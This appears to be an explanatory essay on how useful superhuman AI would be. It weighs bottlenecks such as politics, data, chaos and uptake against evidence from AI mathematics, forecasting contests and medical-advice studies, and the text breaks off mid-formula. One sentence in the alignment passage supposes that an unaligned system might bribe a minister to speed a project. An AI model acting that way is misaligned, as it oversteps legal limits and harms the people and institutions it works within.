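# Would superhuman general intelligence be useful? The limits on turning knowledge into results

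## What would it mean for superhuman intelligence to be useful?

Superhuman general intelligence means an artificial intelligence (AI) system better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. Technologists, economists and political scientists disagree about how much the world would gain from one. Some expect such systems to end most disease and multiply economic growth. Others think the world already has more good answers than it uses, and that money, materials, time and consent are scarcer than intelligence.

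In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI firm suggested that AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. The obstacles he describes are political and economic. Households do not want to pay more for water, and unionised workers at the water authority do not want to lose their jobs to automation. Business owners object to crews tearing up the streets, and the finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. Many poor countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who gets in their way.

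Most of these people are not mistaken. The worker who expects automation to eliminate jobs may well be right, and a better explanation of the engineering will not help. A different bargain might, such as a subsidy for the poorest households or a promise of other work. Fukuyama writes that cities lack an implementation plan, which is an awkward way to put his case, since drawing up plans is mental work. His view is that a machine might understand the obstacles perfectly and still be unable to overcome them. Whether he is right depends on whether a workable bargain exists in the city in question, and nobody can tell that by reasoning alone.

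### From an answer to a benefit

Several steps lie between a good answer and any gain from it, and the water case has all of them:

- Find the answer. Engineers design the treatment works and the pipe network.
- Get people to believe it. Officials and residents who cannot check the design have to trust it.
- Decide. The finance minister has to put water ahead of something else.
- Coordinate. Households, the union and local businesses have to go along, or at least stop resisting.
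- Build. Crews lay the pipes, with steel, cement and money from somewhere.
- Test. Someone runs water through the system, finds the leaks and fixes them.
- Spread. The network reaches the outlying districts, and then other cities with different soil and different politics.

The steps don't always happen in the order listed. When a test fails, the engineers go back to the design, and Fukuyama stresses that product innovation has always depended on long rounds of trial, failure and revision.

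A bottleneck is the scarce step or input that limits the result, no matter how plentiful the others become. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by recruiting more pilots. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and his essay is the fullest optimistic treatment of the question by someone who takes bottlenecks seriously.

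A made-up example shows how a bottleneck limits the value of intelligence. Suppose a water project takes ten years, one of which is spent on the design. A machine that produces the design in an afternoon cuts the total to about nine years. In general, if finding the answer takes a share *s* of the time, removing that step speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which here is 1.11. The machine saves much more time if it also shortens the other nine years, for instance by helping the ministry reach a settlement sooner or by scheduling the crews better. Cutting those years by a third would bring the project down to six years. Much of the argument over superhuman intelligence is about how much it could shorten this remaining work. Economists have more careful versions of this arithmetic, known as weak-link models.

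### How capable a system?

Writers on the subject have different machines in mind. Fukuyama moves between artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with human mental abilities, and a "superintelligence" that exceeds them. Some authors reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that outperforms whole organisations.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead defines "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything that a person working remotely can do with text, sound, video, a keyboard and the internet, and it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeats the definition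 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the dangers of AI. Such a system would count as superhuman general intelligence, though his definition also requires that it run faster than humans and in many copies.

None of these definitions implies a machine that knows everything. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve themselves, points out that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, though discussions of runaway self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume otherwise. The paper adds that resources would still be limited even with perfect algorithms and hardware, because a civilisation in our solar system would start with only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and would expand slowly beyond it.

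A system's usefulness could depend as much on what it is allowed to do as on how intelligent it is. Fukuyama imagines a machine that invents a better mousetrap but depends on others to make it. Amodei imagines one that can also order the parts and direct the people or robots who assemble them. So they disagree partly about the value of intelligence and partly about how much equipment and authority the machine would have.

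### Output, lives and solved problems

"Useful" can mean that an economy produces more, that people live better, or that somebody solves a particular problem. These often happen together, but not always.

The usual measure of production is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Amodei puts it at about $2,000 a person in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. GDP can rise simply because people work more hours or because firms install more machines. Economists call the growth that is left over total factor productivity, and they find it by subtraction:

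$g_A = g_Y - \alpha g_K - (1 - \alpha) g_L$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_K$ the growth of capital (such as machines and buildings), $g_L$ the growth of labour, and $\alpha$ the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If $\alpha$ is one third and output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, then capital accounts for 1.33 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.67. The remaining 1 point is total factor productivity, $g_A$, which includes the effects of better designs and methods, but also of better laws and measurement errors. Data centres count as capital, so an economy could grow quickly because of AI while only part of the gain appeared as total factor productivity.

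GDP misses a good deal of what makes clean water worth having. It includes the pipe-layers' wages and the later output of people who would otherwise have been ill, but not the life of a child who escapes cholera or the hours a family no longer spends fetching water. It can even fall as access to water improves, since a household that stops buying from an extortionate reseller spends less. Amodei makes a similar point about leisure activities such as swimming and talking to friends, which produce no economic value but matter a great deal to people.

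In the narrowest sense, superhuman intelligence is useful if it solves a given problem. A mathematical proof is finished once someone has found it and others have checked it. It needs no construction or political approval, and it may never affect economic output. Discovering a cure for a disease, however, leaves most of the steps towards eliminating the disease still to come. Amodei himself distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating the disease.

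Some of the dispute comes from mixing these meanings. Fukuyama's main claim is about economic growth, while Amodei's most confident predictions are about medicine. Both men could fairly say they were right if superhuman intelligence cured several diseases in a decade but growth stayed well below the boldest forecasts.

### Is intelligence the scarce input?

Fukuyama's central claim is that a lack of intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on growth today, meaning the constraint that has to loosen before anything else can help. He is answering people who talk of rich economies growing by 10, 15 or 20 percent a year, when 2 to 3 percent now counts as substantial. He observes that humanity already has more collective brainpower than ever, and that growth ultimately depends on making real objects. He argues that the planet could not sustain 8 billion people at an American standard of living,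 and that at 10 percent annual growth China, America and Europe would soon run short of land, water and energy. He also thinks recent experience has misled Silicon Valley. Software companies grew very fast because copying a program costs almost nothing, but companies that make physical things reach diminishing returns much sooner.

The water case supports him well, but the general claim is harder to establish. An input can be both plentiful and valuable, so the fact that humanity has more brainpower than ever does not show that adding more would be worth little. The argument from resources depends on growth continuing to use land and energy much as it does now, and finding ways to use less is one of the jobs people would give a superhuman system.

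Amodei instead proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, task by task and over a stated period. Economists use the term for labour and capital, where it means how much more a business produces with one more worker or machine when everything else stays the same. Amodei lists five factors that limit the returns to intelligence.

| Limiting factor | Why more intelligence may not help | Amodei's examples |
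|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments take time, and many have to follow one another | Cells and animals, hardware, communication with people |
| Need for data | Reasoning cannot settle a question without observations | Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system small errors compound, so far more computing power buys only slightly longer forecasts | Three bodies moving under one another's gravity |
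| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments are hard to change | Rules for clinical trials; nuclear power, supersonic flight, even elevators |
| Physical laws | No ingenuity removes them | The speed of light; the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information |

Amodei expects most of these limits to soften over time, with only the physical laws staying fixed. At first, he thinks, the other factors heavily limit what intelligence can do, but later it "routes around" them. A system short of data might help build a bigger particle accelerator. One that has to wait for animal experiments might develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and one held up by a slow approval process might help improve it.

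Amodei's discussion of malaria shows how this could work. Treatment has to reach patients every time they catch the disease. A vaccine that people need only once is much simpler to distribute, and releasing altered mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease would take one or a few central actions. Intelligence helps here by finding a solution that needs less coordination from everyone else. Similarly, a city that cannot agree on new water mains might do better with a cheap, reliable household filter, if someone could invent one that was good enough. Amodei also observes that people tend to adopt technologies they can choose for themselves, as they did with mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa, while technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision. Fukuyama's example of municipal water is a hard case because it also needs a collective decision.

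Amodei is less sure about such cases than his reputation as an optimist would suggest. He guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one. He says he is less confident about economic development, citing corruption and weak institutions, and he describes annual growth of 20 percent in poor countries as his "dream scenario", not his forecast. His main evidence for hope is that several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century after their planners got a few large decisions right, such as promoting exports. That shows that good decisions raise growth, but it is weaker evidence that other countries lacked knowledge, because the East Asian policies have been public for decades and many countries are still poor.

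Nobody has put a number on the marginal returns to intelligence. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about whether AI could speed up growth roughly tenfold, lists the economic value of superhuman intelligence as an open question. It suggests quantifying this by asking how much more a person would be worth to the economy with a brain ten times larger or faster, and how much extra energy that brain would use. If the person would be worth enormously more, very fast growth might not need a large expansion in computing power. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that AI will probably help to build even better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will by then limit progress. Anyone who doubts that those factors will be the limit has reason to expect far more from AI than he does.

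### Useless, slow or limited

Hardly anyone defends the claim that superhuman intelligence would be useless. Amodei describes a similar view, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and rejects both it and the opposite view that the world would change within days. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the worry, but doubts that either fully holds it. Cowen's response, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, supports that doubt. Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he considers human imperfections and existing laws and institutions stronger constraints than Amodei does.

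Other sceptics also accept that AI could be useful. Fukuyama says it may bring huge productivity gains and mentions robotaxis. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that calling AI "normal" does not understate its impact, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Dror Poleg, who writes a newsletter on technology and cities, comes closest to the strong claim. He says that cheap intelligence does not solve humanity's basic problem, but he expects it to help diagnose disease, design materials and tutor children.

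Poleg uses traffic as an example. Even if every car drove itself brilliantly, the roads would still clog if each one looked for the fastest route for its own passenger. A central system could fix that by slowing some cars and sending others on longer routes. The technology might well work, but passengers would have to accept losing a few minutes for the sake of strangers. Poleg concludes that consensus is the scarce resource.

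The sceptics argue that the benefits would come slowly or that they would be limited, and these are separate claims. If the benefits are only slow, the city eventually gets its water, but people who die during a twenty-year delay never benefit. If they are limited, some cities never get it, however long the machines work on the problem. Amodei's list includes both kinds of obstacle. Approval rules mostly cause delays, whereas the speed of light sets a fixed limit.

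The question of usefulness also assumes that the system does what its users want, which researchers call being aligned. Amodei makes this assumption explicit, writing that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way. If the system were not aligned, the question would be about risk instead. Assuming alignment means that human constraints still apply, whereas a system willing to bribe the minister might get the pipes laid sooner. The assumption does not specify who the users are. The households, the union and the finance minister want different things, and if the ministry can consult a superhuman adviser, the union probably can too.

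## Which problems does greater intelligence help to solve?

Objections from a union or a finance minister matter only if a superhuman system has found a better plan than people already had. Some problems may have no better solution. In noughts and crosses, for example, the system would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old. Several writers suspect that many important problems also leave little room for improvement, and that the returns to intelligence fall off before any human or physical obstacle matters.

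### Arguments for a ceiling

In 2026 the economist Noah Smith collected and answered these arguments in his newsletter, Noahpinion. One comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and that people are wrong to picture it as something like height, which can always increase. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which hardly makes a difference once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that clever people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will be faster and have perfect recall. But he thinks people already get most of those advantages from external tools.

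Smith had considered a similar idea. He wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but sounds like any fairly smart person when he talks about where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody can choose lunch much better than a fairly smart person can.

Chollet's comparison of intelligence to the roundness of a ball works better for single judgements than for long chains of them. Suppose a reasoner gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time, which is already close to perfect. If the argument has 100 steps and all of them must be right, the reasoner succeeds only 37 percent of the time. A machine that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds 90 percent of the time. So an improvement of less than one percentage point per step can more than double the success rate. Long proofs and large programs have this structure.

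In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines can far outdo people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, such as chess. In many others, they say, no reasoning can remove much of the error, because the outcome is partly random or the data do not exist, and people are already close to the lowest error possible.

Forecasting shows what this means in numbers. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event's true chance, given everything anyone could know today, is $p$, and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

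$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the forecaster's own mistake, and better thinking reduces only the second. If an incumbent has a 70 percent chance of winning an election, a flawless reasoner forecasts 70 percent and has an expected score of 0.21. Someone who forecasts 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22, so perfect thinking would remove less than a twentieth of that person's expected error.

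In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor drew from this the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted being somewhat vague about how much to allow for poor calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time.

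However, nobody can observe $p$. It depends on the available information, so a good private poll might move it from 70 to 95 percent and cut the irreducible part from 0.21 to about 0.05. An outside observer also can't distinguish a forecaster who has reached the limit from one who keeps missing a pattern in public data, unless someone else forecasts better.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that the supply of facts limits what intelligence can do. People know only scattered facts about the world, he says, and use reasoning to fill the gaps. A better reasoner fills them faster but produces no new facts. Sosin considers the results close to godlike where the gaps are smooth and answers are easy to verify, as in coding, mathematics and most administrative work. But most of what matters is the behaviour of complex systems, where little can be inferred from the known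 facts about what lies between them.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends this to the skills that AI systems learn. People have written a great deal about raising money or negotiating with militias, but almost nobody has recorded the steps involved. Reed compares training a system on such writing to teaching a chess program from match commentary. Some of the missing information does not exist yet. For example, what customers will pay for a new product emerges only when someone tries to sell it. Reed still expects superintelligence to come, but through years of use in the real economy. He doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers could produce it alone.

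Sosin is right that reasoning alone does not produce observations, but it does help people choose which ones to collect. How much time that saves depends on how long experiments take. His argument also does not settle how much people could still learn from the facts they already have. The mathematics results are directly relevant to that question.

### Chaos

Even unlimited data would not help much in predicting chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors compound. Amodei lists chaos among the limits on what intelligence can achieve.

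Suppose errors double every day, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size $E$. If the error at the start is $e$, the forecast lasts

$T = \log_2(E/e)$ days

A forecaster who starts with an error of one part in 1,024 of $E$ can forecast ten days ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Forecasting twenty days ahead takes measurements 1,024 times as precise, and thirty days takes measurements about a million times as precise. A superhuman system might design much better instruments, but each doubling of their precision would add only one day.

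In a chaotic system, it can be impossible to predict when an event will happen but still possible to estimate how often such events occur. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given date next June, but past records show how wet June usually is. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know the strongest wind to expect in a century, but not when it will come. A system that can act also needs long forecasts less, since it can measure again tomorrow and correct its course. It is unclear whether politics is chaotic in this strict sense. Elections have no known time over which small errors double, and the case for a limit on predicting them rests on how well the best forecasters do.

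### Mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest place to look for a ceiling, because it has no irreducible error. A proof is right or wrong, and a program such as Lean can check it line by line without any experiments or measurements. If machines had stalled at the level of good mathematicians, Chollet's view would have seemed strong.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of solutions by AI systems or by people relying heavily on them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on 20 November, working with internal versions of the company's Claude models.

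The biggest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the problems as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27 percent. It withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal in research at this level. *On mass-produced math* puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 a result. But the model had tried about 4,000 problems and succeeded on about one in eleven. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000, which is still cheap for problems that specialists had failed to solve for years.

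So people were nowhere near the limit in mathematics, even though they had the same axioms and published literature as the machine. It isn't clear that the machine was near the limit either, since more than 3,600 problems remained unsolved.

The AI systems don't seem to be merely searching for counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 out of 372 in OpenAI's release, also about a fifth.

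It is harder to say whether the machines produced new ideas or made unusually good use of old ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described finding one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. That fits Sosin's account well, since the technique was already in the literature and the machine found other problems where it applied. Sauer nevertheless called the solutions deeply creative.

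Other proofs look less like recombination. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the machine's proof horribly written and based on a completely new and bizarre construction, which she called alien. If this proof fills gaps between known facts, those gaps can be very large.

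The same theorem also suggests a limit on what greater intelligence can do. For many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard method gives is "NP-hard", which means that a fast general way of doing it would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most experts believe have none. If the experts are right, a superhuman system will not find such a method either. Mathematicians have also known since 1970 that no procedure can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution.

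### What the proofs are good for

These results have had little practical value so far. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page paper that was a large step towards the later full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The paper proves a limit on how far the count of prime numbers can be from its predicted value. Leech and colleagues rate its significance as unprecedented and its practicality as "none". It turns some algorithms that rely on chance into ones with a guaranteed result, but the original algorithms are already fast.

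Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. He thinks people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics works. He expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas, they would find many uses for them, some practical. When he wrote, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. So even in mathematics, people still have to understand an answer before they can benefit from it, unless they are content to leave the understanding to machines as well.

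Cryptography may be an exception, since a weakness in a widely used code matters as soon as anyone knows about it. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 running Claude to look for such weaknesses, and found some. Otherwise, the gains so far are mostly solved problems, which are the narrowest kind of gain. Two months is too short to judge the October results, and a pure mathematician would say the theorems were worth having anyway.

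### Forecasting

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, it looked likely to hold. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 questions. The best models beat the average of a human crowd but were clearly behind superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. Somewhat later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead on ForecastBench, the institute's test. That lead was equivalent to about a year of AI progress, and the institute's central estimate was that models would close it in November 2026.

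By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

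Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the result, raised several objections. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, forecasters point out that the human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so comparing their scores with the baseline requires a statistical adjustment. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the baseline by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from a database, which is a different sort of task from forecasting an election.

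The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest in which its professionals and AI systems, or bots, compete in the same season, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and negative scores mean the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
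|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94 percent of the time. But the best individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

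De Neufville (2026) recalls in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions. In August 2026 he thought they were close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, but the public leaderboard he cites supports his view. AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

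So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, but only just. AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not meaningfully outperformed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, discusses forecasting among predictions that it considers already falsified or soon to be. On this evidence the prediction has not yet been falsified, but it could be soon. AI might be level with trained forecasters because it has reached a limit, or it might be a season or two from overtaking them. The bots improved too little between spring and summer to tell which is happening. If they are still level in 2028, after several more generations of models, the case for a limit will be much stronger.

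There is already some evidence of a limit to how good forecasts can get. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench questions for which forecasters could see a market price, which pools the beliefs of many traders. By 11 August the test had covered 527 forecasters, human and machine. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may already be about as good as a forecast can get, or the traders, superforecasters and machines may all miss the same things.

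### What machines add besides cleverness

Smith grants in Noahpinion that human intelligence may already be close to the point of diminishing returns, and that machines may never be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. He still expects huge productivity gains, for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent any one machine is.

The first reason is that people can copy machines. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, whereas a society can build more data centres by reinvesting part of what it produces. Smith compares this to finding a way to make more land in any city. Robots would extend the same advantage to physical work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calculates how this could affect prices. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would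 cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best models stopped improving. The saving would be smaller in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both need the latest model.

Copies help most when the work divides into many separate pieces. OpenAI could set its model to work on 4,000 problems because none had to wait for another to be solved. A thousand copies of a good forecaster could cover a thousand elections, including local ones that no professional would forecast, but they will not make any one election much more predictable. Adding forecasters can also make a team less accurate. In the summer contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the best ten.

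Smith's second reason is unwritten know-how. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, no single person knows how to do this, even at Zeiss, because the knowledge is made up of many small tricks spread among many employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths have built up similar know-how over four decades, which is partly why other countries find them hard to replace. Smith imagines an American refinery that fits its plant with sensors and its workers with smart glasses and gloves. An AI system would analyse the recordings and keep suggesting small changes. Many would fail, and the refinery would quickly adopt the ones that worked.

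This is the most practical of his ideas, and it is also an answer to Reed, because it creates records that did not exist. But it needs real-world testing at every stage, because each suggestion is a small experiment on a running plant, and the company has to be willing to record everything. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly for several reasons, discuss this kind of knowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think systems may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because firms are reluctant to share sensitive data. A refinery that ran its own system could avoid sharing its data, but what the system learned would stay inside the refinery. Smith also sees a drawback if such knowledge does spread, because a firm has less reason to work out methods that rivals can reproduce in months.

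His third reason is the most speculative. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress. Language models then learned to write fluently, though no one can state the rules they follow. Smith suspects that other parts of nature and society also have regularities that are real and usable but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain to a colleague. He calls these "cloud laws" and suggests looking for them in plasma, turbulence and economics. If they are common, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with good tools can approach what AI can do, because people can share only what they can put into words.

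Cloud laws would also mean that some of the error we consider irreducible comes from patterns nobody has been able to see. Forecasting offers a rough test. If politics had such patterns and today's systems could detect them, the bots should be outperforming professional forecasters, and by the summer of 2026 they were not. Plasma and turbulence look more promising, because researchers can repeat the same laboratory conditions thousands of times, which they can't do with elections.

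## Do people act on advice that is better than their own judgement?

Machines have caught up with the best human forecasters and overtaken people in much of mathematics, but somebody still has to act on their answers. Uptake means whether people and organisations act on the sound knowledge they receive. Organisations have their own reasons for not using good advice. There is now a good deal of experimental evidence about individuals, most of it from medicine. In many of the experiments, people missed much of the benefit of advice that was better than their own judgement. Most of the advisers were well short of superhuman, so the reasons people missed this benefit matter more here than exactly how much they missed.

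### Patients and chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario.

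The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full text of the scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', which implies that it named one in just under half of its responses.

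The transcripts show roughly where the information went missing.

| Stage | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot talks to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the chatbot |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user left important information out of the first message. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, so they got narrow answers.

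The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In the exchange in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the user who got the right advice had written that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly.

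The second loss is more surprising because the right answer was already on the participant's screen. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of those were on the doctors' list. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 percent of those were on the list. Random choices from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34 percent of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

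Part of this second drop comes from the scoring. A response counted as correct if it contained any condition on the doctors' list, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. This favours long lists, and the chatbots gave longer lists than the participants did.

The chatbots were also much less accurate at recommending what to do. Given the full scenario, they chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, so a participant who copied their recommendation every time would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Participants who used the chatbots chose correctly at most 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

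The chatbots in the study are now old. Bean and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in April 2025, and today's systems would do better on the scenarios by themselves. The researchers say it is unclear whether real users would also do better or whether the gap between the chatbots alone and people using them would widen. They also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. Using the same three chatbots, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. So a more articulate patient got much better results from the same chatbots, but still did about a third worse than the chatbots did alone.

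### Asking and understanding

Patients often don't know which details matter, so doctors ask questions to find them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a real patient's story and the cases in most tests of medical AI, where someone has already selected and ordered the relevant facts.

Chatbots can also be designed to ask questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with one built to seek context. The ordinary chatbot asked a clarifying question in 8.0 percent of its first replies, and the other in 87.7 percent. American participants tried both on their own health questions and preferred the one built to seek context. Their preference doesn't show that they made better decisions, but it is encouraging that the questions didn't put them off. Greater intelligence would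 probably do more to fix this failure than any other in the Oxford study, since a superhuman adviser should be at least as good at interviewing as a good family doctor.

Failing to understand advice is a different problem, and how much it matters depends on the advice. A person with a sudden severe headache can follow advice to go to hospital without knowing what a subarachnoid haemorrhage is. Understanding matters much more when the adviser offers several possibilities and leaves the recipient to choose, as the Oxford chatbots did. It also matters when the recipient has to apply the advice later to a new case.

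### Doctors with better advisers

Doctors also leave good advice unused, so lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from April 2026 with 101 American generalist physicians. The cases came from real requests that generalists had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The researchers then compared the plans with specialists' lists of appropriate and harmful actions.

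Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but the gains were modest, and they still did worse than leading models working alone. In cases where they used the chat, they sent an average of 1.8 messages. The transcripts contain many sound recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did in their chats.

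The marking may exaggerate the problem, because it often treated an unstated step as a missing one. A physician could lose marks for not writing down a follow-up appointment that seemed too obvious to mention, although the same rule applied to the models.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, in which 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

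The gain from any adviser of this kind depends on four numbers:

$\text{gain} = w\,r - v\,(1 - s)$

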